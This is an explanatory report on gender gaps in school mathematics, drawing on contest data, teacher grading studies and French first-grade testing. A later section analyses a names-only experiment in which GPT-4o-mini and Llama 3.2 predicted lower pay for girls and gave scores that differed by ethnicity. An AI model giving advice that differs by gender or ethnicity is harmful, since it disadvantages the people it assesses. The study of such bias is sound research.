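Boys scored higher than girls, with a d of 0.31 in grade 9 and 0.39 in grade 12, based on the standard deviation of all participants' scores. Both gaps are more than twice the OECD gap in PISA 2025. The data are from the United States only, are nearly two decades older than PISA 2025, and cover students who had mostly chosen or been encouraged to take part.

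### Who enters, and why it matters

That last difference makes the contest averages hard to interpret, because self-selection can distort the gap in either direction. If teachers put forward any boy who likes mathematics but only the girls who excel at it, the girls' average will be too high and the measured gap too small. If many of the strongest girls prefer to do something else, the measured gap will be too large. Selection can distort the gap even when girls and boys take part in nearly equal numbers. In 2000, 48 percent of the AMC 10 participants who stated their gender were girls, but they may have been a more or less select group than the boys. Ellison and Swanson consider the contests a poor source on average performance for this reason.

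The gap in participation also widens as students get older. There were 11 percent more boys than girls in grade 9 and 35 percent more in grade 12. Twelfth-grade boys who took part were also 2.5 times as likely as the girls to score 100 points or more. Together, these two differences meant that 3.4 boys reached 100 for every girl who did.

Ellison and Swanson see evidence in SAT scores that girls who are strong in mathematics are less likely than boys at the same level to enter the AMC. They regard 100 points on the AMC 12 as about as hard to reach as 780 or 800 on the mathematics part of the SAT, a test that many US students take for college admission. Among students with such SAT scores, there were about two boys for every girl, compared with 3.4 in the contest. The two tests do not measure quite the same thing, which may explain part of the difference.

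They think selection matters less at still higher scores, because the contest has an obvious appeal for students who could score 120, only about one twelfth-grader in 10,000. Yet the imbalance is larger at that level, at close to eight boys for every girl in grade 12. So self-selection may explain a good part of the gap among good students but leave most of the gap among exceptional ones unexplained.

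### The best 500 in each grade

Ranking students within their own grade avoids having to compare scores from different years. Among the 500 highest-scoring ninth-graders, Ellison and Swanson found 4.6 boys for every girl. Among the 500 highest-scoring twelfth-graders there were 7.4. The share of girls falls both with age and with rank:

| Rank within the grade | Girls in grade 9 | Girls in grade 12 |
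|---|---|---|
| Top 5,000 | 30.5% | 21.8% |
| Top 1,000 | 21.1% | 14.6% |
| Top 100 | 11.0% | 7.5% |
| Top 50 | 8.4% | 6.8% |

The boys' majority grows down each column with each stricter cut-off, as the PISA model predicts. The percentages for the top 50 are uncertain because they are based on very few girls (about four per grade).

From grade 9 to grade 12, the share of girls drops by between a fifth and a third. Both columns refer to the same number of students in a grade, so the cut-off is about equally strict. The share should therefore stay about the same if girls' and boys' scores differed in average and spread by a fixed amount and equally many of each continued to enter. Something during high school moves girls down the ranking or out of it.

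Students have to improve a great deal to keep their rank within their grade. The 500th-best ninth-grader ranked about 8,350th among participants of all ages, while the 500th-best tenth-grader ranked about 3,230th. A ninth-grader who wants to stay 500th the next year must therefore pass about 5,000 other participants. Many of the top students come from schools with advanced courses and coaching outside normal hours, so this progress depends partly on what a school offers.

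Ellison and Swanson followed individual students from year to year. Among students who started with similar scores, girls improved less on average than boys, their improvements varied less, and they were more likely to stop taking part. There were also fewer girls than boys among newcomers with high scores. Ellison and Swanson calculated that the biggest reason the gap grew was that fewer girls made the large gains that take a student from the middle ranks to the top.

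A stronger reaction to disappointment among girls is a likely cause of one of the smaller contributions to the gap. Students who score above a threshold on the AMC qualify for a prestigious second exam. Those who just miss it are about as good at mathematics as those who just pass, so disappointment is the likely reason for any difference in what the two groups do the next year. Narrowly missing the threshold made boys about 3 percentage points more likely to drop out of the contest, and girls about 5. Relative to the dropout rate of students just above the threshold, that is an increase of 9 percent for boys and 15 percent for girls. A smaller study of the Dutch Mathematical Olympiad by Buser and Yuan had estimated an effect of 11 points for girls and almost none for boys, but it had so few students that these estimates were very imprecise. In the much larger American data, boys clearly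 react to disappointment too, and the difference between the sexes is about 2 points.

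## Why grades and tests disagree about girls and boys

Girls lead by about 0.13 standard deviations in teachers' mathematics grades, and boys lead by about 0.14 in PISA, so the gender gap differs by about 0.27 standard deviations between the two measures. This figure is rough because the grades and test scores come from different students, countries and decades. But several studies with both measures for the same students also find that teachers' marks favour girls more than test scores do, by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations.

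Teachers may cause part of this shift by rewarding good behaviour or by marking girls more generously. The tests may cause another part if their questions or conditions suit boys better. These explanations can all be true, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Behaviour and self-discipline

The psychologists Angela Duckworth and Martin Seligman studied 198 eighth-graders in Philadelphia taking nearly identical courses, so girls could not get better grades by choosing easier ones. *Gender Gap in GPAs Seen as Linked to Self-Discipline* (Davis, 2007) reports that girls had higher grades in mathematics, English and social studies. Students, parents and teachers rated girls as more self-disciplined. The researchers also gave each student a dollar and offered two dollars to those who would wait, and girls waited more often. In a second group of 164 students, girls reported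 about an hour of homework a day, almost twice as much as boys.

In *Self-Control, IQ, and Academic Achievement in Adolescence* (Duckworth, 2008), the link between gender and overall grades fell from 0.26 to 0.12 standard deviations when the statistical model included self-discipline. Self-discipline could therefore account for about half of girls' lead in those grades.

Teachers gave both the grades and some of the self-discipline ratings, and they may have rated students as disciplined partly because those students did well. In the group of 164, the correlation with grades was 0.56 for teachers' ratings but only 0.34 for students' ratings of themselves, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. But the link does not come only from teachers' impressions, because the choice between one dollar and two, which does not depend on anyone's opinion of the student, also had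 a correlation of 0.34 with grades.

It is less certain that girls are much more self-disciplined in general. Elena Silva, a policy analyst whom Davis interviewed, objected that some of the differences were small. In a national survey of 900 people aged 14 to 22, Duckworth found that girls scored only 0.13 standard deviations higher than boys in self-control.

Cornwell, Mustard and Van Parys (2012), in *Non-cognitive Skills and the Gender Disparities in Test Scores and Teacher Assessments*, studied the question in a much larger sample of US primary school pupils, about 9,400 in kindergarten and 5,800 by fifth grade. The children took a mathematics test, and their teachers rated their mastery of the same skills without knowing the scores. After kindergarten, white boys scored at least 0.13 standard deviations higher than white girls on the test, but teachers rated the two groups about equally.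 Black and Hispanic boys did roughly as well as girls on the test but generally received lower ratings.

Teachers also rated the children's "approaches to learning", which includes class participation and effort on assignments. Girls' average rating was about 15 percent higher. Cornwell and colleagues found no significant gender gap in teachers' mathematics ratings among white children with the same test score and the same approaches-to-learning rating in an earlier grade. Using an earlier rating makes it less likely that a teacher's opinion of a child's mathematics influenced both ratings, but it does not help if successive teachers share preconceptions about girls.

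When they used the earlier rating to estimate children's current behaviour in a further analysis, white boys received mathematics ratings 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations *higher* than white girls with the same test scores and behaviour. Copur-Gencturk and colleagues, in *Teachers' Perceptions of Students' Mathematics Proficiency May Exacerbate Early Gender Gaps*, reached a similar conclusion from the same national survey. On average, teachers saw a girl as equally good at mathematics as a boy with similar test results only if they also thought she worked harder and behaved better.

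So whether these teachers favour girls depends on whether behaviour should count towards a mathematics rating. Girls get better ratings than boys with the same test scores, which means teachers overrate them if the rating should reflect only mathematics. But girls also get less credit than boys who work equally hard, so if hard work should count, teachers underrate them.

### Marking with and without names

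A more direct way to look for favouritism is to compare marks from teachers who know the student with marks from examiners who do not. Researchers calculate

(girls' named mark − girls' anonymous mark) − (boys' named mark − boys' anonymous mark).

If teachers are more lenient than examiners, but equally so towards girls and boys, both brackets grow by the same amount and the difference stays at zero. A real gap in knowledge also cancels out, because it appears in both marks. The difference therefore measures how much more generously teachers mark girls, provided that the two marks reflect the same knowledge and girls and boys respond in the same way to both kinds of assessment.

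Israel's school-leaving exams come close to meeting these conditions. Lavy (2008), in *Do gender stereotypes reduce girls' or boys' human capital outcomes?*, used results from secular Jewish high schools, where students take two exams in each subject. Their own teacher marks the first, a school exam. One to three weeks later they take a state exam with the same format and questions from the same bank, and two outside examiners mark it without seeing the student's name.

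Terrier (2016), in *Boys Lag Behind*, made the same kind of comparison for 4,490 sixth-graders in 35 French middle schools, mostly in deprived areas. The anonymous mark came from a national test and the named one from teachers' average grades for the term. The results, in standard deviations, were:

| | Anonymous mark | Teacher's mark | Shift towards girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, mathematics | Boys ahead by 0.15 | Girls ahead by 0.17 | 0.32 |
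| France, literacy | Girls ahead by 0.43 | Girls ahead by 0.46 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Israel, mathematics | Girls ahead by 0.11 | Girls ahead by 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Israel, physics | Girls ahead by 0.02 | Girls ahead by 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Israel, English | Boys ahead by 0.11 | Girls ahead by 0.07 | 0.18 |

In both countries, teachers' mathematics marks were more favourable to girls than anonymous marks. In France, the difference was large enough to reverse the gender gap.

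Lavy looked for other explanations before concluding that Israeli teachers were biased against boys. Teachers might have lowered boys' marks for bad behaviour, but Lavy had no data on behaviour and instead controlled for the mark that a student's mathematics teacher had given the year before, which should reflect similar conduct. In this smaller sample, the shift in mathematics fell only from 0.118 to 0.104. Examiners might also have recognised girls' handwriting, but the shift was about as large in subjects where students mostly write numbers or tick boxes. The short interval between the exams did not seem to matter either, because results were almost the same for an English exam that students retook four months later.

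Lavy's strongest evidence for bias is that the shift varied with the teacher's gender, age and experience, which would be odd if it came only from the students. But students may behave differently with different teachers. The rules also allowed schools to adjust the exam mark to reflect a student's earlier results. Lavy thought teachers rarely did so, because the ministry penalised schools whose marks differed too much from the state's. If teachers did adjust marks this way, some of the apparent bias would be credit for earlier work.

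The larger French figure is harder to interpret. Teachers' grades there covered a whole term and may have included homework, whereas the national test took two short sessions and did not count towards a student's grades. Girls may do better when the result matters or when the work is spread over months. Terrier found that controlling for detentions, warnings and exclusions did not significantly change the result, but these records cover serious misbehaviour and barely reflect who listens in class. Still, a general reward for good behaviour should also have raised girls' literacy marks, which showed no significant shift.

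Teachers may be encouraging whichever gender they think will find the subject difficult. *Stereotypes, Discrimination and the Gender Gap in Science* compared anonymous written exams with face-to-face oral exams for French students seeking research careers. The oral examiners favoured women in mathematics and philosophy, and men in literature and biology.

Such encouragement could affect what students later learn. Terrier found that when a French mathematics teacher favoured girls by one standard deviation more than other teachers did, girls gained an extra 0.14 standard deviations relative to boys in anonymous tests by the end of ninth grade. This happened because girls learned more rather than because boys learned less. The most promising girls are unlikely to have been systematically placed with the teachers who marked girls most generously, because French pupils change schools at the start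 of sixth grade and head teachers know little about them when forming classes. But those teachers may also give girls more attention in class, so the grades alone may not explain the gain.

Some teachers favour boys. Lavy and Sand, in *On The Origins of Gender Human Capital Gaps*, found that when Israeli teachers favoured boys in the early years of school, boys' later results improved and girls' got worse. The same bias made boys more likely, and girls less likely, to take advanced mathematics in high school.

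### Unfamiliar questions and test conditions

Bias in marking cannot explain why the gender gap differs between two externally marked tests. Oakley and colleagues followed English pupils born in 2000–2001 and found that girls and boys did equally well in the mathematics exams at 16. Yet English boys led by 12 points in PISA 2015 and 13 points in PISA 2018, which tested students born slightly earlier and slightly later, respectively. The exams covered what pupils had learned in class and counted towards their future, while PISA does neither. Girls were ahead on Israel's anonymously marked mathematics exams, which follow the school syllabus.

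This fits one of the conjectures that O'Dea and colleagues mention, that girls do less well on material they have not covered in class. It does not prove the conjecture, because the exams and PISA also differ in how much is at stake, and the English groups were not identical.

Time pressure is another possible cause. Jacquelynne Eccles, a psychologist whom Davis interviewed, said that girls have much more anxiety and that it harms their performance on timed tests such as the SAT. She pointed to studies in which women earned better college grades than men who had outscored them on admission tests. Those studies do not show that anxiety caused the difference, since harder-working students would also get better college grades than their test scores suggest.

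Girls lead by 30 points in reading in the same PISA assessment, so neither a general dislike of timed tests nor the use of computers can be the whole explanation. Any effect of either would have to be specific to mathematics. Computers also don't explain the recent growth in boys' lead well, because most countries already used them for PISA in 2015, when the average gap was about half its present size.

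### Confidence and stereotypes

Women are less confident than men in their mathematics and more anxious about it, according to research reviewed in *Gender gaps in Mathematics and Language*. One popular explanation is stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse when they fear confirming a bad stereotype about their group. The worry is supposed to take up working memory, the limited capacity for holding information in mind that students need for hard problems.

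The review *Mathematics Anxiety* describes an experiment by Johns and colleagues. One group took a mathematics test with no mention of gender. A second group first heard that the researchers were studying why women did worse. A third heard the same but also learned how stereotype threat can cause anxiety. Women did worse than men only when they heard the stereotype without the explanation.

Larger studies in schools have not found that stereotype threat lowers girls' mathematics scores. In a Dutch experiment with 2,064 students aged 13 and 14 (*Replication Data for: Stereotype threat experiment – high schools*), researchers exposed some students to stereotype threat before a mathematics test and removed it for the others. Girls exposed to the threat scored 0.05 standard deviations lower than the other girls, and the difference was not statistically significant. The data were about 28 times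 as probable if the threat had no effect as if it had the effect the researchers expected.

Earlier researchers applied the theory to a calculus exam and estimated that nearly 5,000 more American women a year would earn credit if the form asked for their gender after the test rather than before. Inglis and O'Hagan (2022), in *Stereotype threat, gender and mathematics attainment*, tested this change in a British mathematics competition for schools and found no evidence of an effect. Both teams had registered their plans in advance, so they could not choose the analysis that gave the most striking result. *Registered Replication Report* describes an attempt to repeat the experiment by Johns and colleagues. It notes that many of the original studies had weak designs and that journals may have published mainly the successful ones.

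These results count against the idea that a brief reminder of the stereotype lowers girls' scores. We can learn little from them about the effect of years of exposure to the stereotype, since girls in both groups would have had that exposure. The economist Michela Carlana studied longer exposure in Italy, using reaction times to measure how strongly mathematics teachers associated science with men. Boys' lead on standardised tests grew more in classes where the teacher made this association more strongly, and girls in those classes were less confident in mathematics. Her study is better evidence than the laboratory experiments that stereotypes matter, but it concerns what teachers do over several years, not what girls feel during the test.

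### When boys' lead appears

If boys' lead on tests came from differences that exist before school, it should be visible when children arrive. Martinot, Colnet and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid emergence of a maths gender gap in first grade*, checked this with results for 2.65 million French children, practically everyone who started first grade between 2018 and 2021. The children took mathematics and language tests at the start of first grade, four months later, and at the start of second grade. For those who started in 2018, the gaps were:

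| Time since starting first grade | Mathematics (d) | Language (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0.02, girls ahead | 0.19, girls ahead |
| 4 months | 0.05, boys ahead | 0.08, girls ahead |
| 12 months | 0.22, boys ahead | 0.14, girls ahead |

By the start of second grade, there were 2.3 boys for every girl in the top 5 percent in mathematics. The gap grew rapidly in all four years.

Children also get older during first grade, but French enrolment rules make it possible to separate the effects of age and schooling. Children start first grade in the calendar year in which they turn six, so a child born in late December starts a year before one born a few days later in January. The older child takes the second-grade test in the same weeks as the younger takes the test for new first-graders. Martinot and colleagues found a large gender gap among children who had been in school for a year but not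 among those of almost the same age who had just started. Among children who took the same test, the gap was no larger for older ones.

Differences in difficulty explain little of the change. The later tests were harder, and harder questions tended to produce larger gaps, but on similar types of question the gap moved towards boys by 0.19 standard deviations over the year, and by 0.18 after Martinot and colleagues allowed for difficulty. They also compared girls and boys who had started with closely matched results in mathematics and language, and the boys still moved ahead. The gap is therefore unlikely to begin because girls are better at language and concentrate on it, although this may still influence which subjects they choose years later.

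Boys' lead therefore seems to come from something that begins with formal schooling, at least in France, but Martinot and colleagues' data don't identify the cause. It could be the way teachers treat girls, but first grade is also when children get separate mathematics lessons and textbooks, and when many parents start to take an interest in their results. The gap was larger in better-off families, and larger still when both parents worked in science, which suggests that home life may contribute. Martinot and colleagues also acknowledge that boys could have some advantage in learning mathematics that shows only once formal teaching begins.

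The two gaps also become clear at very different ages, which is a reason to treat them as separate problems. French boys are ahead on tests after a year of school, while girls' lead in mathematics grades is clear only from middle school, and mainly in North America.

### School closures during the pandemic

French schools closed for at least 52 school days in 2020. If schooling produces boys' lead, the gap should have grown more slowly that year, and it did. The gap normally grows by about 0.18 standard deviations between the middle of first grade and the start of second, but Martinot and colleagues found that it grew by 0.07 less for the children who missed school. They also cite earlier research in which the gap shrank over the summer holidays.

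International results seem to point the other way. *Girls Losing Ground*, a UNESCO and IEA brief by Eck, Hencke and colleagues, examined 47 education systems with long TIMSS records. Fourth-grade boys were significantly ahead in 52 percent of them in 2019 and in 81 percent in 2023. The brief suggests the pandemic may be partly responsible, citing studies in which longer closures went with larger losses in mathematics, often especially for girls. Time away from teachers and classmates may also have reduced girls' confidence. But in *Global Math Gains for Girls Are Slipping, Report Finds* (Tamez-Robledo, 2026), Eck called this "just the hypothesis".

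The two findings can both be true. The French children who missed part of first grade in 2020 were in fourth grade in 2022–23, when TIMSS tested that grade. School closures could have delayed the gap at first and widened it later, for example if girls found it harder to catch up, but no one has shown that this happened. Boys' average lead in PISA kept growing between 2022 and 2025, well after schools had reopened, so closures would need a lasting effect to explain the whole trend.

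### How much grades and tests have in common

Students who get good grades usually also do well on standardised tests. *What No Child Left Behind Leaves Behind* (Duckworth, Quinn and Tsukayama, 2011) cites correlations of 0.62 to 0.66 between the two. Squaring these figures shows that grades and test scores share about 40 percent of their variance. Some of the rest is measurement error, since students have bad days and teachers differ in strictness, but some of it reflects real differences in what grades and tests measure.

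Duckworth and colleagues followed US children through middle school and found that IQ predicted later changes in test scores better than self-control did, while self-control better predicted changes in grades. In one of their two samples, they traced the effect of self-control on grades to homework and classroom conduct. They argue that self-control helps students learn the material their teacher sets, while intelligence helps them solve problems they haven't been taught to solve.

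The correlation also shows that gender is only weakly related to the mismatch between grades and test scores. If both have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.64, the difference between a student's grade and test score has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.64) = 0.85. A shift of 0.27 towards girls is about a third of that. In a random pair of one girl and one boy, the girl has the better grade relative to her test score only about 59 percent of the time.

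O'Dea and colleagues cite evidence that school grades predict success at university at least as well as test scores do, probably because university also rewards steady work. It would therefore be a mistake to treat grades as a biased measure of what tests measure accurately. Girls' lead in grades and boys' lead on tests are both real, so any claim about who is ahead in school mathematics has to specify whether it is about grades or tests.

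## An experiment on names: higher predicted mathematics scores and lower suggested pay for girls

In their names-only experiment, Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo asked a language model to predict students' general mathematics scores and their scores in the AMC 10. They also asked what the students should earn and how likely they were to become a chief executive (CEO). Their main model was GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model that OpenAI released in 2024.

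### How the experiment worked

Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo collected 50 girls' first names, 50 boys' first names and 50 last names for each of five ethnic groups (White, Hispanic, Chinese, Indian and Thai). They paired every first name with every last name in the same group, which gave 5,000 full names per group and 25,000 across the five groups. They then paired the White first names with the last names of the other four groups, which added 20,000 names and brought the total to 45,000. They left out Black names because many Black Americans have last names of European origin, which look the same as White ones.

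Some names came from delegates to academic and music competitions and others from lists of the most common names in a population. Native speakers checked that each name was typical of its group and gender, and the researchers dropped ambiguous ones. They acknowledge that competition delegates tend to come from better-off families. They expect this to affect the ethnic groups about equally, but do not discuss whether it affects girls' and boys' names equally.

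There were four prompts, which in paraphrase asked the model to:

- give predicted mathematics scores for these students;
- give predicted AMC 10 scores for these students, out of 150;
- suggest hourly pay for these people as research assistant interns;
- rate from 0 to 10 how likely each student is to become a CEO.

Each prompt also told the model to answer only with numbers and without further context.

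The model makes a prediction for each of the first two prompts and suggests pay for the third. A student's later result can show that a prediction was wrong. Suggested pay is advice, so an employer who followed lower suggestions for girls would pay them less.

Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo call the answers to the first prompt "school math scores", but the sample prompt they print mentions neither a school nor a scale. Most of the model's average answers are between 79 and 89, so they look like marks out of 100. It is unclear whether they represent teachers' grades or standardised test scores, and the gap between girls and boys runs in opposite directions on the two.

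The sample prompts refer to students in the plural, so the model probably answered for several names at once. The researchers do not report how many names they put in each prompt, or in what order, although order can matter more than gender. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) gave small open models a sentence with a blank, such as one about someone celebrating a 45th birthday, and asked which of two names fitted better. Depending on the model, the first name was between 2.5 and 22 times as likely to be chosen as the second. Gender changed the odds by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.2. Choosing between two names is a different task from scoring each of them, but if a prompt lists all the boys first, an order effect could look like a gender gap.

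### The regression

To analyse the answers, Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo used a linear regression with terms for ethnic group, gender and the combination of the two. Five groups and two genders make ten averages, and a regression with all these terms has ten coefficients, so it reproduces the averages exactly. Within one ethnic group it comes down to

answer = boys' average + D × G + remainder,

where G is 1 for a girl's name and 0 for a boy's. D is then simply the girls' average minus the boys'.

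They estimated the precision of D with a bootstrap. A computer draws a new sample from the answers, in which the same answer can appear more than once, and recalculates D. The spread of D across 1,000 of these samples estimates how much it would vary by chance.

### What GPT-4o-mini answered

In the table below, the first number in each cell is the average for boys' names. The number in brackets is the girls' average minus the boys', and an asterisk marks differences that are not statistically significant.

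| Names | School mathematics | AMC 10 | Pay per hour | CEO rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87.8 (+0.9) | 135.6 (−0.4*) | $20.40 (−$0.30) | 7.7 (−0.1) |
| Indian | 85.6 (+1.4) | 128.4 (−1.0) | $20.10 (−$0.50) | 7.1 (−0.4) |
| White | 84.7 (+2.0) | 133.9 (+1.0) | $20.10 (−$0.20) | 7.2 (+1.1) |
| Hispanic | 82.2 (+1.9) | 122.9 (+0.3) | $18.50 (−$0.30) | 6.2 (+0.4) |
| Thai | 79.2 (+0.6) | 113.2 (−0.2*) | $17.90 (−$0.10*) | 5.6 (+0.1*) |

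Girls have higher predicted school mathematics scores than boys in every group. Their lead is 1.4 points, or 1.6 percent of the boys' average, if all groups count equally.

On the AMC 10, the model predicts higher scores for White and Hispanic girls than for boys, and lower scores for Indian girls. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo correctly conclude that the model no longer gives Asian girls an advantage in a competition, but only Indian girls are significantly behind. Across the five groups, the differences almost cancel out, with boys ahead by an average of 0.06 points out of 150.

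Suggested pay is lower for girls in every group, by 10 to 50 cents an hour. The researchers write that the model suggests lower wages for girls "in all races", but this slightly overstates the result because the 10-cent difference for Thai names is not significant. The largest gap, 50 cents for Indian names, would cost a girl $100 over 200 hours of work.

The experiment measured pay differences between ethnic groups with a formula from the economist Gary Becker, which divides the gap in pay by the lower-paid group's pay. For Chinese boys compared with Thai boys, the result is (20.4 − 17.9) / 17.9 = 0.14. For gender, the same formula gives 0.026 for Indian names and 0.010 for White names. The model's suggested pay therefore depends much more on ethnicity than on gender.

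The CEO ratings do not favour boys overall. White girls have the highest rating of any group, 8.3, and Hispanic girls are rated higher than Hispanic boys. Girls are at a disadvantage only among the Chinese and Indian names in the table, although Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo's conclusion lists girls among the groups at a disadvantage in leadership predictions.

They had expected White names to get the highest scores and Hispanic names the lowest. Instead, Chinese names came first on both mathematics questions and Thai names last. Among boys, the distance from first to last is 8.6 points in school mathematics, more than four times the largest gap between girls and boys. (The paper gives this as 8.6 percent, but it is a difference in points, equal to about 10 percent of the Chinese boys' average.)

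### A second set of answers

The paper also contains a second set of mathematics predictions for the same five groups, in a table about students with Western first names. The numbers there are quite different:

| Names | Girls' lead in school mathematics, main table | Girls' lead in school mathematics, second table | Girls minus boys on the AMC 10, main table | Girls minus boys on the AMC 10, second table |
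|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.4* | −0.7 |
| Indian | 1.4 | 2.8 | −1.0 | −2.4 |
| White | 2.0 | 3.8 | +1.0 | +0.3* |
| Hispanic | 1.9 | 3.5 | +0.3 | −0.3* |
| Thai | 0.6 | 1.7 | −0.2* | −2.0 |

Girls are again ahead in school mathematics in every group, but their average lead is 2.5 points instead of 1.4. Their lead nearly doubles for White names. On the AMC 10, only the gap for Indian names, where boys are ahead, is significant in both tables. The lead of girls with White names shrinks to 0.3 points, which is not significant, and the lead of girls with Hispanic names disappears.

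The differences between ethnic groups are even less stable. White boys' average predicted AMC 10 score is 20.7 points higher than Thai boys' in the main table, but only 1.0 point higher in the second.

Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo do not explain the discrepancy. They may have rerun the prompts or used a different selection of names. The discrepancy could also arise if a prompt names several students, because one student's score may depend on who else is listed, and the second table includes students with White first names and Thai or Chinese last names. The direction of the gap in school mathematics seems reliable for this model, but its size is uncertain by a factor of about two. The second table does not cover pay or CEO ratings, so it cannot be used to check those answers.

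### How certain the gaps are

The results may be less precise than the sample of 45,000 names suggests. The 2,500 full names for girls in each group contain only 50 different first names. Girls and boys share the same last names, so the gender gap in each group depends on how 50 girls' first names compare with 50 boys'.

Suppose the model's average prediction varies between first names of the same gender with a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the girls' lead is then

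2 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.4 points,

and a lead has to be about 0.8 points to be significant. In the main table, the lead of 0.6 for Thai names would fall short, and the lead of 0.9 for Chinese names would only just pass. With the same spread but 2,500 independent names on each side, the standard error would be seven times smaller. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo do not state whether their bootstrap drew new samples of first names or of full names, so it may have used the smaller figure.

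Chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. The five groups have different first names, and girls have higher predicted school scores in all of them. If each direction were equally likely, girls would be ahead in all five groups only one time in 32. The same reasoning applies to suggested pay, which is lower for girls in all five.

The researchers have not published the list of names because they were concerned that rare names could identify real people. This makes the results harder to check independently, although they offer the list to other researchers on request.

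### Llama 3.2

The second model in the experiment was Llama 3.2, from Meta. It mostly refused to predict school mathematics scores or to rate students' chances of becoming a CEO, but it did answer the questions about the AMC 10 and pay. The table has the same format as the one for GPT-4o-mini:

| Names | AMC 10 | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 91.1 (+2.1*) | $18.10 (+$0.10*) |
| Indian | 95.4 (−1.1*) | $19.60 (−$1.40) |
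| White | 94.7 (−3.2) | $19.80 (−$1.20) |
| Hispanic | 88.7 (−1.6*) | $18.70 (−$1.00) |
| Thai | 84.5 (+0.2*) | $17.20 (−$0.70) |

Girls' suggested pay is 4 to 7 percent lower than boys' in four groups, compared with at most 2.5 percent lower in GPT-4o-mini. There is no significant gap for Chinese names. So the lower suggested pay for girls appears in two models from different companies.

Llama 3.2 would not answer the question about school scores, so there is no such support for girls' higher predicted scores there. On the AMC 10, White girls are 3.2 points behind boys in Llama 3.2's answers and 1.0 point ahead in GPT-4o-mini's main results. Llama 3.2's predictions for boys are 29 to 45 points lower than GPT-4o-mini's in every group, so the choice of model changes a student's predicted competition score far more than the student's gender does.

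A model's refusals can distort a comparison even on questions it usually answers. If Llama 3.2 refused more often for some names than for others, the remaining girls' and boys' names would no longer be a balanced sample. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo do not report refusal rates by gender or ethnic group.

### Western first names and the strength of the gender signal

The results for the 20,000 mixed names suggest that first names help explain why the gender gap differs between ethnic groups. With Chinese first and last names, GPT-4o-mini predicted that girls would lead in school mathematics by 0.7 points. When White first names replaced the Chinese ones, the predicted lead rose to 3.1 points. In Llama 3.2's pay suggestions, the same change turned an insignificant difference of 10 cents in girls' favour into a gap of $1.10 in boys' favour.

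One likely explanation is that the models detect gender less well from Chinese first names. In English spelling, these names lose the characters and tones that help a reader tell a girl's name from a boy's. Native speakers had confirmed the gender of each name, but a model may not associate the name with the same gender. A small gap for Chinese or Thai names could therefore mean that the model often cannot tell girls from boys, rather than that it treats them more equally.

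This would also change the interpretation of another of the paper's findings. With a Western first name, the average predicted school score rises by 0.3 points for girls with Chinese last names and by 1.8 points for girls with Thai last names. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo suggest that a Western name helps these girls avoid stereotypes of Asian women as submissive or quiet. But boys with Chinese last names lose 2.1 points when they have a Western first name. If the Western name mainly makes the student's gender clearer, girls should gain relative to boys, as they do in both groups, even if stereotypes about Asian women play no part.

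However, a weak gender signal cannot explain everything. GPT-4o-mini's pay gap is 30 cents for Chinese names and only 20 cents for White names, although the White names should make gender clearer. Asking the model to identify each student's gender would help settle the question.

### Tests on newer models

No one appears to have repeated the school mathematics question on models released in 2025 or 2026. The closest follow-up, by the same researchers, is *Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI* (Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo, 2026), which uses two models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The researchers asked the models for competition mathematics scores for students from nine ethnic groups, using prompts in English, Chinese or Thai and varying the script of the names. Their regressions included gender, but they report only the results for ethnicity.

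Those results differ greatly between the models. DeepSeek-V3 gave Chinese names the highest scores in every version of the test and ranked White names among the bottom three. GPT-4o-mini ranked White names third when the names were in the Latin alphabet, and first when they were in Chinese or Thai script. The gender gaps are much smaller than the ethnic ones, so they may also depend on the model and the script.

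Other researchers have also found higher scores and lower suggested pay for women in newer models, though in job applications and salary negotiations rather than schools. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models scored job candidates with women's names higher than identical candidates with men's names, and the difference was significant for all but Llama 3.3 70B. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) found in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* that four models from different companies all recommended lower salary targets to women than to men. But when four models invented workers in *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), the median pay gap between men and women in the same occupation was zero.

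There is also direct evidence that the direction of a gender gap can differ between current models. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) gave ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026 short phrases in the style of a young child, such as one about a favourite doll or action figure. They asked each model to imagine the writer's name, age and gender.

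Two models attributed stereotypically masculine phrases to girls more often than feminine phrases to boys, although for one of them the difference was significant only when the control phrases, which stated the writer's gender, were included. Three models did the opposite, and five showed no significant difference. Guessing a writer's gender is a very different task from predicting a mathematics score, but the variation between models is a good reason not to assume that a result from GPT-4o-mini holds for later models.

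Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in education, reported in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*. They asked six models to act as school counsellors and make decisions about students, such as which course or college to recommend. Instead of a name, each description contained one of 14 labels, eight of which combined gender with race. Each answer corresponded to a score from 1 to 4, and the researchers compared it with the score for the same description of "a student" with no label.

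OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the smallest differences of the six models. For every label except "working-class", its average score did not differ significantly from the score for an unlabelled student. These 13 labels included all eight that specified gender. This held even when the label was the only information about the student, the condition most like a prompt with only a name. But Adamczyk and colleagues did not ask for mathematics scores or pay, and they did not compare girls directly with boys. A gap of one or two points out of 100, as in GPT-4o-mini's predictions, would also be hard to detect on a scale with only four possible answers.

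## How the predicted scores compare with recorded ones

Predicted scores can match real ones in four ways. The direction of the gap is right if the correct group is ahead, and its size is right if that group is ahead by the correct amount. The level is right if the scores are as high overall as the real ones, and the spread is right if they vary as much from student to student. Suppose girls actually average 72 and boys 70, and a model predicts 90 for every girl and 88 for every boy. The direction and size of the gap are right, but the level is 18 points too high, and the scores don't vary among students of the same gender.

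### School mathematics

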